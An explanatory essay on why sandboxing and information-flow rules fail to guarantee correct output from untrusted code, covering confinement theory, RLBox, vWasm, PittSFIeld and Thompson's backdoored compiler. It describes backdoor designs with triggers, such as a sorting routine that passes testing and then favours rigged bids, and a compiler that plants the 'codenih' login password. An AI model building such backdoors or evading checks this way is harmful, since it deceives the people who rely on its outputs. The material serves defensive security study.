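# Why confinement fails when the untrusted code's output is itself trusted

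## What sandboxes and information-flow rules guarantee

Confinement, or sandboxing, means running a program so that it can read, write and call only what a policy allows. Web browsers confine the code that pages send them, and phones confine the apps that people install. Information-flow control is a related, finer-grained technique that restricts which of a program's inputs can influence which of its outputs. People use both against untrusted authors. An untrusted author is a person, organisation or AI system that may have written the code to do harm, rather than an honest programmer whose code has bugs.

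Neither sandboxes nor information-flow rules guarantee that a program's output is correct. For much software this matters little, but it is a serious problem when people build on the output, such as the machine code a compiler produces from source code or the model a training run produces. Harm can then pass through the output, which is the one channel a sandbox has to leave open. The best-known case is Ken Thompson's C compiler, which inserted a backdoor into a program it compiled.

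### Confinement

The term "confinement" goes back to Lampson (1973). *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes a customer program that gives data to a service program and gets a result back. Protection systems of the time could already stop the service from reading or altering anything else, but the service could still harm the customer by leaking the data to the service's owner or by "not perform[ing] as advertised". In the note, confinement addresses the leak by preventing a program from transmitting information to any program except its caller.

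An untrusted service with memory can keep a customer's data until the service's owner calls. It can also write the data to a file, encode it in the bill, or vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the bits from changes in the system's speed. Channels like the last one, which were not designed for communication, are called covert channels. "A Note on the Confinement Problem" gives three rules for closing all these leaks: a confined program keeps no memory between calls, any untrusted program it calls is also confined, and the caller determines everything that goes into the remaining channels. Under the third rule, the customer calculates the bill from the vendor's published terms, and the service may reject the call but may not change the figure. The rule is harder to apply to the main result, because a customer who could work that out would hardly need the service.

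Lampson saw no general technical remedy "short of program certification" for services that return wrong results, but he noted that the customer can use the wrong outputs as evidence to claim restitution, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. This helps only if the customer notices the error. A customer would probably notice a wrong payroll, but probably not one altered instruction in four megabytes of machine code. If the service's author also chose when that instruction takes effect, restitution may come too late to be much use.

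*The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing* (Sammler, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proves what a sandbox guarantees to the program around it. Its example is a system call that prints a number and overflows a buffer in the operating system if the number exceeds 999. A trusted program stores 42 in memory and prints it. Untrusted code running alongside could make the call itself with 1000, or guess where the 42 is stored and overwrite it with 1000. A sandbox that isolates memory and blocks system calls stops both attacks. The paper proves that these two kinds of isolation are enough to preserve any safety property of the trusted code, whatever untrusted code runs next to it, and a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof) verified the proof. The theorem applies only if the argument that the trusted code is safe assumes nothing about the values it receives from the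 untrusted code, so it doesn't cover a program that relies on those values being correct.

### Noninterference and its integrity form

Access control leaves a gap even when the correctness of a program's output doesn't matter. Once a program has legitimately read a file, permissions don't limit where the contents go next. Information-flow rules close that gap. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) first described the standard rule, noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, explains it in terms of domains, which are parts of a system with their own security standing. One domain does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later sees.

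For a single program there is a compact formula. In the version that Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, use, a program f takes a secret input a and a public input b, and returns a secret output c and a public output d. It is noninterfering if, for every a and a′,

f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d).

Change the secret in any way, and the public output stays the same.

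The definition compares two runs, so watching one run can't settle whether it holds. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, illustrate this with a program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret number is odd and otherwise leaves it at 0. No instruction copies the secret, and when the number is even, no assignment takes place. A monitor that checks assignments as they happen then has nothing to stop, but the 0 still reveals the secret's last bit. A check of the program text can catch this leak before the program runs because it covers both branches. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, devised a check simple enough to go into most existing compilers and named confinement as an important application.

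The same formula protects integrity if the labels secret and public are replaced with tainted and untainted. It then requires that tainted inputs have no influence on untainted outputs. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, give the example of an aircraft, where data from the in-flight entertainment system must not affect the autopilot, but the autopilot may send an estimated time of arrival to the passengers' screens.

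K. J. Biba first worked out integrity as the mirror image of confidentiality in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. The study defines integrity as a guarantee that a subsystem will perform as its creator intended, and it assumes that an outside agency has already found that the subsystem performs properly. It addresses threats from other subsystems and leaves internal threats, which arise when a subsystem is itself malicious or incorrect, to program verification. In one example, a logistics program calls a library subroutine to find the best route. The subroutine needs at least as much protection from malicious modification as the program that calls it. But if an untrusted author wrote the subroutine to do harm, protecting it from modification only ensures that it will perform as that author intended.

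### Why every function passes

A short proof shows the limit of both rules. If a deterministic program keeps nothing between calls, and its sandbox lets it read only x and write only y, then x alone determines y, whatever the program's code. So y = g(x) for some function g.

Let g be any computable function. A program that reads x, computes g(x) and writes the result to y touches nothing else, so it satisfies the sandbox policy. It also satisfies noninterference, because it still writes g(x) when we change u, the inputs that are supposed to have no influence. Neither argument depends on which function g is. Now suppose g is the function the user wants, and h agrees with g except on one input, where it returns whatever the attacker likes. The programs that compute g and h both satisfy the two policies, so a test that checks only those policies can't tell them apart.

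Programs that read eight bits and write one bit can compute 2^256 different functions. If the user wants a particular one, the two policies together exclude none of the others.

Real sandboxes also limit running time, memory and output size, which excludes some functions. These limits usually don't prevent wrong answers, because wrong answers mostly take less computation than right ones. A program that returns a constant, for example, needs almost none. Dropping the proof's assumptions doesn't help either, because a program that is allowed to remember earlier calls or draw random numbers can still misbehave in all the same ways, and in some additional ones.

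None of this is new. Li and colleagues observe that a noninterfering method given a trusted value a can return a + a, or any constant, and ask what happens when the caller uses the result as an array index. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that a system can damage integrity "simply by computing data incorrectly", so strong enforcement requires a proof of correctness, which they call "often a daunting obstacle".

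Confidentiality does not have this weakness, which explains why sandboxes have a better reputation than the argument above would suggest. If malicious code garbles a secret instead of processing it properly, the secret is only safer. Li and colleagues compare this to shredding a piece of paper. Confidentiality and integrity are mirror images in the formulas, but the symmetry fails in practice because people usually need the code's output to be accurate, and nobody needs that of a shredded secret.

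### A sorting routine from an untrusted author

Suppose a purchasing office collects sealed bids, sorts them with a routine written by an untrusted author, and awards the contract to the first bid on the sorted list. Today's bids are 4,100, 3,900 and 4,077, the last from the author's accomplice. The correct output is 3,900, 4,077, 4,100.

The first requirement is that the routine cannot access files, the network, or the office's other data. A malicious routine can meet this requirement and still cheat by keeping a counter in its own memory. It sorts correctly for its first 500 calls, which is enough to pass acceptance testing. After that, it puts the last bid in the pile at the top, and the accomplice makes sure to bid last.

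The office adds a second requirement, that the output depends only on the input list. This rules out the counter, because the same list must now give the same result on every call. The author then moves the signal into the list. The new routine sorts correctly unless a bid ends in 77, and it puts any such bid first, which gives 4,077, 3,900, 4,100. Hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its author chose is called a backdoor, and the feature that activates it, here the two sevens, is its trigger. A few hundred random test bids may include one that ends in 77, but random testing has almost no chance of finding a twenty-digit trigger. The office could label the bids themselves as tainted, since strangers submit them, but noninterference would then forbid the sorted list from depending on the bids, which would make the auction impossible.

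The third requirement is that the output is in order. This is the first requirement that concerns the content of the answer, and it rules out the last trick, but a routine can still leave bids out. A routine that drops every bid below the accomplice's returns 4,077 and 4,100, which are in order. A routine that always returns an empty list also passes, because an empty list counts as ordered. If the office also requires the output to have the right length and contain only numbers from the input, the routine can repeat a bid and return 4,077, 4,100, 4,100.

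The fourth requirement is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as it did before. This is weak alone, since returning the list unchanged satisfies it, but only one list can meet both this requirement and the third. Suppose two lists are both in order and both rearrange the same input. Each must begin with the smallest number in the input, so they agree in first place. If we remove that first number from both, the remaining lists are still in order and still contain the same numbers, so they agree in second place, and so on to the end. Any routine that meets both requirements on every input therefore always returns the right list, whatever its author intended.

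The last two requirements therefore form a full functional specification, which states the correct outputs for every input completely enough that the user would accept any output it permits. The second requirement is now redundant, because a list that the input fully determines cannot depend on anything else. The first is still needed, because a routine may sort perfectly and also mail the bids to a competitor, which the sandbox prevents. The routine may also crash or run forever, but the office will notice either failure.

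The condition "acceptable to the user" is easy to get wrong. Suppose the office sorts records, each with a bidder's name and a price, and two bidders have both offered 3,900. Either may come first without breaking any of the four requirements, so the untrusted author decides who gets the contract. The four requirements are enough for an office that only wants to see the range of prices, but this office needs a fifth, perhaps that equal bids stay in the order in which they arrived.

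To find out whether the sorting routine meets the specification, the office could demand a proof that covers all inputs, or it could check each output as it comes. Li and colleagues define both kinds of correctness: a program f is correct if f(x) is the right answer for all x, while a single output is correct if f(x) is the right answer for this x. The office needs only the second. One pass over the output confirms that it is in order, and counting how often each number occurs in the input and output confirms that one is a rearrangement of the other. These checks take less work than sorting. The checking code then becomes part of the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, but the sorting routine does not.

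Checking the fourth requirement takes the input as well as the output, because the output alone can show that the items are in order but not that they are a rearrangement of the input. Birgisson and colleagues build this into their framework. Their general policy consists of an expression to evaluate before the program runs, another to evaluate after, and a relation that must hold between the two values. A monitor saves the first value and prevents the program from finishing normally if the relation fails. For the sorting routine, the saved value is the list of bids.

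### When the code itself carries the untrusted label

A defender of information-flow rules could fairly reply that the proof above took the code as given and covered only its inputs. If the code's author is untrusted, the code should also be labeled untrusted, and an integrity rule then protects the user.

Noninterference can be applied to untrusted code by counting the code itself among the tainted inputs. If F(c, x) is the result of running code c on input x, noninterference then requires that F(c, x) = F(c′, x) for every pair of programs c and c′. The trusted output must be the same whichever program the author supplied, so an output that depends on the untrusted code can't be used where a trusted one is needed.

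The older integrity models reach the same result by a different method. In MITRE's low-water-mark policy, every active program and store of data has an integrity level. A program that observes something of a lower level drops to that level, and it may modify only things at or below its own level. Executing code counts as observing it, so a logistics program that runs a low-integrity routing routine drops to the routine's level and can no longer update the transport plans. The document calls the policy's behavior "rather disagreeable" because levels can only fall, and a program can lock itself out of data it needs until it is restarted.

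Li and colleagues use two code examples to argue that nothing returned by untrusted code has an integrity guarantee. In the first, a method that should add two trusted numbers computes a − b, or a − a, instead of a + b. In the second, a class that should store a file handle and return it later stores the handle minus itself. Both pass the type checker, the part of the compiler that enforces the labels. One remedy is to mark all data returned by untrusted code as tainted by the code's author. This is safe, but it also means that the office cannot use its sorted list.

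Endorsement is a deliberate exception to an integrity rule, in which somebody accepts untrusted data as trusted. In Jif, a variant of Java with information-flow labels, one example function accepts an integer from anybody, replaces negative values with zero, and returns the result as a value that a user called Alice fully trusts. The compiler allows this only if the function runs with Alice's authority. It checks who may endorse the number, but not whether being non-negative is a good enough reason for Alice to rely on it. Li and colleagues note that someone with sufficient authority can endorse an arbitrary integer and use it to index an array, and the compiler will accept the code.

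Systems often endorse data because it has a valid digital signature, which shows who sent the data and that nobody altered it on the way. This is a good reason if the concern is an unreliable network, but not if the author is untrusted, because the author made the signature.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared commercial and military security policies and proposed a model that explicitly requires a reason to trust the code. As Li and colleagues describe it, important data may change only through transformation procedures, which are governed by two kinds of rules. Enforcement rules, which a computer can apply, determine which user may run which procedure on which data. Certification rules require someone to establish that each procedure keeps the data in a valid state. A security officer usually does this by hand, which Li and colleagues consider error-prone for large systems and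 impractical for code that a user has just downloaded. The model is sound enough, but it depends mostly on certification, which it does not provide.

In one arrangement, the exception does not weaken the guarantee. Li and colleagues describe a wrapper that returns the untrusted result if it passes a check and a known good value if it fails. Suppose the check is the full specification of sorting, and the known good value comes from a slow sorting routine that the office wrote itself. Then F(c, x) is the right list for every c, so the wrapper satisfies noninterference with respect to the untrusted code inside it, running time aside. (A type checker would still require an explicit endorsement, since it tracks labels and not values, but a proof would support that endorsement.) If an error message replaces the slow routine, the untrusted code's author gains some influence over whether an answer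 arrives, but not over which answer it is. The author can choose any output that the check accepts, so if the check tests only for order, the author can again choose among all ordered lists.

### Narrow properties and full specifications

Most checks used in practice deliberately leave much of a program's behavior unrestricted. A narrow security property rules out one class of harm and leaves the result otherwise free. For example, it may require that the printed number be below 1,000, or that a program write only inside its allotted memory. Li and colleagues sort integrity policies into program correctness, noninterference, and data invariants, which are conditions such as "this index lies within the array" or "no file has the date 32 June". Their invariants are mostly narrow properties. Birgisson and colleagues later showed that their general form of correctness includes these invariants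 as special cases, while information flow remains separate.

Narrow properties are appealing because they take little effort to use. Somebody can state them once and apply them to thousands of programs, and a monitor or a simple analysis can often enforce them. In 2003, Li and colleagues set verification and output checkers aside in a short section because they took so much effort that hardly anybody was applying them. Compilers with machine-checked proofs have appeared since, so the effort should be reassessed in each case. The usual obstacle to checking a program against a full specification, however, is the lack of one. A specification for sorting takes two lines, but nobody has written one for many of the programs that people would like to get from strangers, and for some of them nobody knows how.

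A user might tolerate some corruption if it could be measured. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* defines two measures: contamination, the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, and suppression, the amount of information about the correct output that is lost. Suppose a program should copy a trusted input t. If it outputs t together with an untrusted value u, the output is contaminated, but all of t is still there. If it scrambles t with random noise, the answer is lost even though there was no untrusted input. Only contamination has a counterpart in confidentiality, while suppression derives from program correctness.

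Measures of how much information a program suppresses are an unreliable defence against a malicious author. They count reversing the bits of an output as no loss, because a knowledgeable user could recover the original. A routine that sorts bids from highest to lowest therefore suppresses nothing, yet an office that doesn't know the order was reversed will give the contract to the most expensive bidder. Averaging over random inputs also hides rare backdoors. One that fires on a single input in 2^64 barely affects the average, but an attacker can deliberately choose the input that triggers it.

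Whether a narrow property is enough therefore depends more on how the output is used than on the program. The worst Daniel J. Bernstein's image decoder can do is return a wrong picture, so containment protects most viewers well enough. But a radiologist using the same decoder in the same sandbox could misdiagnose a patient because of a wrong picture.

The same questions apply to any program from an untrusted author. Who relies on the output, and do they look at it themselves or pass it straight to a machine? What is the worst a wrong output can do if an adversary chooses when it occurs? What can someone check, either in advance for all inputs or on each output as it arrives, and does the check guarantee a correct answer or only exclude one kind of damage? How much work does the check take, and how much code does it add to the trusted computing base? The purchasing office relies on the first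 line of the list, a wrong first line sends the contract to the wrong bidder, and one pass through the list plus a tally of its entries catches every wrong list.

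## An image decoder and a sandboxing compiler: where containment is enough

For some untrusted programs, a sandbox is enough protection. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) argues this for jpegtopnm, an image decoder that reads a JPEG file, uncompresses the picture, writes it out as a bitmap (a grid of pixels) and exits. Decoders like this one have often had bugs that let an attacker use a malicious file to take over the program and do anything the program could do.

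### Bernstein's argument and its premise

Bernstein proposes an "extreme sandbox", which an administrator can build from ordinary Unix tools. The decoder starts with one open file to read and one to write, and a limit of zero on new ones stops it from opening other files or network connections. The only part of the file system it can see is an empty directory. It runs under a user identity that no other process shares, so it can't interfere with other programs. It also can't start new programs, and its memory is capped. Unless the operating system has a serious bug, the decoder can then communicate only through the two files it was given.

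Suppose an attacker uses a malicious JPEG to take complete control of the decoder. The sandbox still limits him to choosing the output bitmap, which he could have done without a bug by saving the picture he wanted as a JPEG. Bugs in jpegtopnm therefore no longer threaten the user's security.

Bernstein explicitly assumes that the user's security requirements allow anyone who influences the JPEG to control the resulting bitmap. He thinks this is reasonable, since he has never heard anyone ask for parts of a JPEG to be protected from each other. The assumption is plainly true for a picture from a stranger's web page. He also makes the assumption, which he calls debatable, that the processor doesn't leak secrets between processes.

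Containment is not enough if the attacker wrote the decoder and the picture is a medical scan. The hospital's scanner made the image, and the decoder's author should have no control over what it shows. Suppose he writes a decoder that paints over a small shadow whenever the file carries a certain patient's number. The decoder reads one file and writes one bitmap, so it obeys every restriction. The attacker can produce any bitmap he likes, as before, but it is no longer true that he could have done so anyway, because he had no control over the scan until the hospital ran his code.

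Cheques deposited by photograph are a mixed case. A dishonest customer could alter the amount in the photograph, and the bank has to guard against that whether or not its decoder has bugs. But the decoder's author could alter the amounts on cheques that honest people deposit. A bug could also help the dishonest customer, by letting them submit a file that shows 900 in the bank's decoder and 100 in everyone else's. If the bank keeps that file as evidence, the fraud will look like the bank's own mistake.

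Containment can't help the hospital here, but the hospital could decode each scan a second time with a program it trusts and compare the two bitmaps. They should match apart from small rounding differences, because the JPEG standard specifies which bitmap each file decodes to.

Bernstein describes a case where confinement failed. The Netscape browser used a separate "DNS helper" program to look up the network addresses of websites, and researchers confined it so that it couldn't touch the disk. A bug in a library still let an attacker take over the helper, change every address it returned from then on, and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein explains that the helper handled data from many sources, and nothing stopped one source from modifying another's data. A malicious author counts as one more source, and his code handles everyone's data.

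### Sandboxed libraries in Firefox

Web browsers apply the same idea to the dozens of outside libraries that decode images, sound and fonts. In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe RLBox, a framework for running such libraries in sandboxes inside the browser. In research builds of Firefox, they sandboxed two image decoders, two video decoders, an audio decoder and zlib, which decompresses web pages. They write that an attacker who takes over an image decoder "could at worst change how images display".

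The sandbox alone didn't achieve this, because Firefox's programmers had assumed that the browser could trust its libraries' output. While it decodes a picture, the JPEG library reports which row it has reached, and Firefox uses that number to calculate where in its own memory to put the row's pixels. If the number is too large, Firefox overwrites something else. The library never leaves its sandbox but causes the browser to do the damage, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. *The Road to Less Trusted Code* (Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team first tried to add the missing checks by hand and repeatedly found that it had overlooked some.

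RLBox therefore gives every value that comes out of a sandbox a "tainted" type. If Firefox's code bases a decision on a tainted value, the compiler reports an error until a developer writes a validator, a short function that checks the value and releases it. The validator must check a private copy, because a library running in parallel could otherwise change the value after it passed. For the six libraries, RLBox found 100 places that needed validation, and 35 different validators of a few lines each covered them all.

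The validator for the row number only needs to confirm that a whole row of pixels fits in the image's memory at the computed position. A malicious library could still deliver the rows in the wrong order or deliver a different picture. Firefox accepts the pixels themselves without checking them. Narayan and colleagues consider this safe because the pixels are simple arrays of bytes that need no further decoding, though it is safe only in the sense that it protects the browser's memory. Their threat model assumes the validators are correct and excludes leaks through timing and similar side channels.

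Zlib is a harder case than the image decoders because its output can be JavaScript, which the browser then runs. If all libraries shared one sandbox, a malicious sound file could take over the audio decoder and then rewrite the scripts that zlib was unpacking. The researchers therefore create a separate sandbox for each combination of browser process, library, website of origin and type of content. An attacker who exploits a bug can then corrupt only content of the same type from the same site. This falls just short of Bernstein's premise, since one user's picture could still affect another's on the same site. A new sandbox for every image would have prevented this, but the researchers found it too slow.

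Separate sandboxes help much less against a malicious library author. UC San Diego, where much of the team worked, claims that RLBox also protects users from supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker gets code into the library. For the browser's memory and the user's files, this follows from the design, but the planted code is present in every sandbox. A malicious zlib could add a line to a bank's script while unpacking it, and the browser would run that line with all the rights of the bank's page.

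Most of the libraries that Firefox isolates in this way today would do little harm if their output were wrong. *RLBox sandboxing*, a page in Mozilla's developer documentation for Firefox, lists two font libraries, two audio libraries, the spelling checker hunspell and the XML parser expat, but no JPEG or PNG decoder. A spelling checker's output goes to a person who can ignore it. Expat deserves more caution, because some web pages are XML documents that contain scripts, and a malicious parser could output a script that wasn't in the page.

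Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge that "some components must be correct, not just isolated". Their example is the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page runs.

### A compiler that proves only containment

Firefox's own sandboxes depend on compilers too. Mozilla compiles each library to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format designed with sandboxing in mind, and a second program translates the result back to C. WebAssembly's rules confine a program only if whatever translates it into machine code enforces them, which has not always happened. In 2021, for example, a faulty optimization let programs escape from two WebAssembly systems, Lucet and Wasmtime.

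Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, present a compiler, vWasm, that rules out such escapes by proof. It works in three stages:

1. The front end translates WebAssembly into an intermediate code that doesn't depend on the type of processor. Nobody has proved anything about this stage, and nobody needs to trust it.
2. The sandboxing pass adds whatever checks are needed to keep the code's memory accesses and jumps within bounds. A machine-checked proof covers this stage.
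3. The printer writes the result out as assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. It has no proof and the user has to trust it, but it translates almost line by line, so a person can review it.

The proof uses a mathematical model of the processor, in which a status field has the value AllOk as long as nothing forbidden has happened, such as an access outside the program's memory. Let c be the code that enters the sandboxing pass, c′ the code that leaves it, and s a safe starting state. Leaving aside some conditions on s, the theorem is that, for every c and every number of steps n,

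status(run c′ from s for n steps) = AllOk.

The guarantee holds "for every c", so the front end needs neither trust nor proof. Whatever intermediate code it produces, through a bug or malice, the second stage either makes that code safe or rejects it. Programmers can therefore add optimizations to the front end, however complicated, without changing the proof. They don't have this freedom with CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, because each of its stages must be proved or trusted.

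For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover what the compiled program computes. It doesn't include WebAssembly's rules for what a program means, and even a sandboxing pass that rejected every program would satisfy it. Suppose a company writes its own payroll program and compiles it with a version of vWasm whose front end comes from an untrusted author. The compiled program can't read the company's other files, but it may pay one employee double.

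Bernstein's argument applies to a website that runs programs uploaded by strangers. The website loses nothing if the front end is malicious, because a stranger could have uploaded a program that did the same thing. The company with the payroll program is in the same position as the hospital, because it wrote the program itself and the compiler's author was not supposed to influence the salaries.

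Proving even this narrow property took about 3,500 lines, and vWasm as a whole took roughly two person-years. The same team built a second compiler, rWasm, in one person-month by translating WebAssembly into a subset of the programming language Rust that prevents stray memory accesses. Its users have to trust the Rust compiler instead of a proof. Bosamiya and colleagues designed vWasm so that it could later be proved to preserve a program's behavior. They expect this to be very hard for rWasm, since it would require a formal model of Rust and a verified Rust compiler.

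### Checking the code when it arrives

A proof about a compiler helps the person who runs that compiler, but someone who receives machine code from a stranger has to trust the stranger's account of how it was made. McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), have the recipient check the code instead. The producer compiles the code with any compiler and passes it through a rewriting tool, PittSFIeld, and the recipient runs a small verifier on the result just before executing it.

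Before each write to a computed memory address, the tool adds an instruction that clears certain bits of the address. This forces the address into the program's own 16-megabyte data area or an unused area at the bottom of memory. To stop a malicious program from jumping past that instruction straight to the write, the tool arranges the code in 16-byte chunks, keeps the two instructions in the same chunk, and adjusts jumps so that they can land only at the start of a chunk. The verifier can check for this pattern by reading the code once from top to bottom, and it rejects any program that breaks it. One version of the verifier is about 500 lines long, not counting an existing program that decodes the machine instructions.

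Earlier tools also trusted the compiler, and McCamant and Morrisett (2005), in *Efficient, Verifiable Binary Sandboxing for a CISC Architecture*, show why that was a mistake. They wrote a short C function that enlarges its working memory 16 bytes at a time until it reaches a forbidden address, then overwrites the data there. MiSFIT, one of the older tools, would allow this because it relied on the compiler to keep working memory in its proper place. More broadly, they argue that a rewriting tool has to preserve the program's behavior, enforce the policy and keep the code fast, and that these aims conflict, so a separate program should check that the code follows the policy.

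The verifier checks nothing else. A machine-checked proof shows, for a simplified model with a subset of the processor's instructions, that code the verifier accepts never performs an unsafe operation. McCamant and Morrisett point out that they have not proved that rewritten code behaves like the original. When a program tries to write outside its area, PittSFIeld normally doesn't stop it. It changes the address to one that is legal but probably meaningless, and the program writes the value there and continues. This is faster than stopping with an error, and it harms only people who need the program's output to be correct.

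PittSFIeld also leaves reads unrestricted, because checking them would slow programs down considerably more than the 21 percent it already slows them on average. A malicious decoder could therefore copy a password from elsewhere in the same process into the pixels of its bitmap, exposing the password if the bitmap is then sent to someone else.

McCamant and Morrisett tested the tool on VXA, an archive system that packs a decompression program into each archive so that people can still open it when its format is obsolete. The decompressor may well come from an attacker, but Bernstein's argument still applies. If the archive's creator supplied both the data and the decompressor, he was entitled to decide the output. He gains nothing by hiding a false document in the decompressor when he could have put it in the data. The argument requires the decompressor to behave the same way everywhere.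 A decompressor that can read the memory around it might show different documents to different readers, and VXA's original sandbox blocked such reads.

### Confining the output as well

In all these cases, containment is enough if every output the sandbox permits is either acceptable to the recipient or itself contained. Someone looking at a stranger's picture would accept any bitmap, but the radiologist would accept only one for a given input, allowing for rounding, and no sandbox restricts the decoder's output that tightly.

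The second half gives the user another option when Y is too large. A compiler's output is a program, so the user can run that program in a sandbox too and ask whether its outputs are acceptable. This is how vWasm and PittSFIeld protect a computer from compilers that nobody has checked. A browser can do something simpler with pictures. It draws each image inside the rectangle the page assigned to it, so a forged bitmap can't cover the address bar. Bernstein recommends something similar for a mail program's list of subject lines, where each message may control only its own entry. The program should process each subject separately and combine them only at the last moment, so that little code can mix them up.

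The second sandbox has to block the particular harm that matters. Browsers already confine JavaScript, so a script altered by a malicious zlib can't read the user's disk. On a bank's page, though, it can still order a transfer, because the browser has to let the bank's real script do that.

Adding more sandboxes only delays the point at which somebody must trust a result in order to act on it. If an untrusted compiler builds a game that can only draw on the player's screen and play sounds, the player risks only a bad game. But the payroll program's output goes to a bank, which pays whatever amounts it lists.

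## Thompson's backdoored C compiler and later attacks on build tools

The idea of attacking a program through its compiler goes back at least to Karger and Schell's *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). Paul Karger and Roger Schell, two US Air Force officers, tested the security of Multics, a time-sharing operating system that the Air Force used at the Pentagon. They considered where a spy could best hide a backdoor, which they called a "trap door". An obvious place is a program's binary, the machine code that the computer runs. A backdoor there doesn't show in the source code, but it disappears when somebody recompiles the program.

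A backdoor in the compiler doesn't have this weakness. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in PL/I, a high-level language. Karger and Schell pointed out that a spy could alter the PL/I compiler to detect when it was compiling this core and add a backdoor to the binary. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, so it could also pass on the alteration whenever somebody used it to compile a new version of itself. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, and said that even several hundred times as much would be a trivial sum to a foreign agent.

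Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* (2002) explains that the backdoors they actually planted were simpler, direct changes to binaries. They put one into the Multics development system at MIT and confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, delivered it to the Pentagon. It was harmless, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system itself. Recompiling would have removed the planted backdoor, but not one inserted by the compiler.

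Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, read about the idea and built such a compiler. He described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He couldn't remember where he had read about the idea and credited an "Unknown Air Force Document", so Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report.

### The three steps

Thompson begins with a program that prints its own source code. This seems impossible at first, because the program would have to contain its full text, including the part that contains the text, and so on without end. The solution is to store the text once, with a gap where the stored text itself belongs, and to use it twice. The program prints the stored text and fills the gap with another copy of it. The same trick works in English:

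Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the instruction. Thompson notes that a self-printing program can carry any amount of extra text, which it also prints.

Next, he shows that a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source code. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, which has character code 11. The C compiler is written in C, and the natural way to handle \v is a line that means "if the programmer wrote \v, produce the character \v". The existing compiler rejects this line because it has no rule for \v. The programmer writes the number 11 instead, compiles the compiler and installs the result. The new compiler can handle \v, so the programmer replaces the 11 in the source with \v. From then on, the source no longer gives the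 number, but each compiler binary inserts it into the next one it compiles.

The attack combines the two tricks. Thompson adds two pieces of code to the compiler. The first recognizes the source code of login, the program that checks users' passwords, and makes the compiled program accept a password Thompson chose. The second recognizes the compiler's own source code and uses the self-printing trick to insert both pieces into the compiled result. He compiles this version, installs the binary and restores the original source. The source code of login and the compiler then shows no sign of the backdoor, but recompiling either one with the installed compiler puts it back.

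Thompson concludes that nobody can trust code they did not "totally create" themselves, and that no amount of checking source code gives protection. He adds that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could hide the same attack, which becomes harder to detect at each lower level. His example proves somewhat less than his first conclusion. It shows that reading source code is not enough, but a user can also examine the binary, or build the compiler with a different compiler and compare the results.

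### Running the original code

In March 2023, Thompson told a conference audience that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. The programmer Russ Cox then asked for it, and his *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) prints the code with explanations and runs it on a simulated 1970s Unix system.

The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. It was shorter than Cox expected because it only compares and replaces text, whereas he had imagined code that analyzed programs deep inside the compiler. Each time the compiler reads a line of source code, the added code checks whether it is the line in login that encrypts the password the user has typed. If so, it appends a few instructions that accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. The compiler then translates the longer line as if all of it came from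 the file.

The code detects the compiler's own source by searching for three pieces of text in a fixed order, because one of them could easily occur in other programs. It inserts calls to itself in the right places and appends a stored copy of its full text to the file. It does nothing when a programmer uses the compiler to print the text at an intermediate stage, where the additions would be visible.

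Cox built a clean compiler, whose binary was 10,724 bytes long, and a backdoored one, whose binary was 12,918 bytes long. When he gave both compilers the same clean source code, each produced a binary the same size as itself. After installing the backdoored compiler, he rebuilt the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

Let s be the clean source code of the compiler, G the clean binary and E the backdoored one, and write c(s) for the binary that compiler c produces from s. Then

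G(s) = G and E(s) = E.

(For E, this was exactly true only after one extra round, because the first backdoored binary contained a different file name.) Rebuilding from clean source therefore reproduces whichever compiler the user already has. Developers often use this property as a test, compiling a compiler with itself several times and checking that the result stops changing. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains that the test finds many honest mistakes but a malicious compiler can pass it.

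Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs, known as PWB, to copy the backdoored compiler, and the login program on its system eventually acquired the backdoor too. But the group noticed that the compiler kept growing as it compiled itself. Thompson later told Cox that this was "just a bug" in his first version, which added an extra zero byte to a piece of stored text on every round. Because Unix rounded the size of a binary up to an even number of bytes, the compiler's binary grew by two bytes every second round. The version Cox ran doesn't have the bug. The group stopped the backdoor from reproducing and ended up with a clean compiler, though according to Thompson they never found out what they had removed. Wheeler writes that the attack was never detected, which is true of the backdoor, although the group did notice the growth.

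The technique also works on modern systems. Cox also wrote a version for the Go programming language's compiler. It makes a program that should print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead, and the backdoor remains even after the compiler is rebuilt from clean source.

### A strict policy for a compiler

Suppose the group at Bell Labs had run its compiler in a sandbox with these rules:

- The compiler may read the source file it is compiling and the standard header files that the source refers to.
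- It may write one binary, as well as temporary files that the sandbox deletes afterwards.
- It may start its own later stages, which run under the same rules.
- It may not use the network, open other files, start or inspect other programs, or keep any memory between runs.

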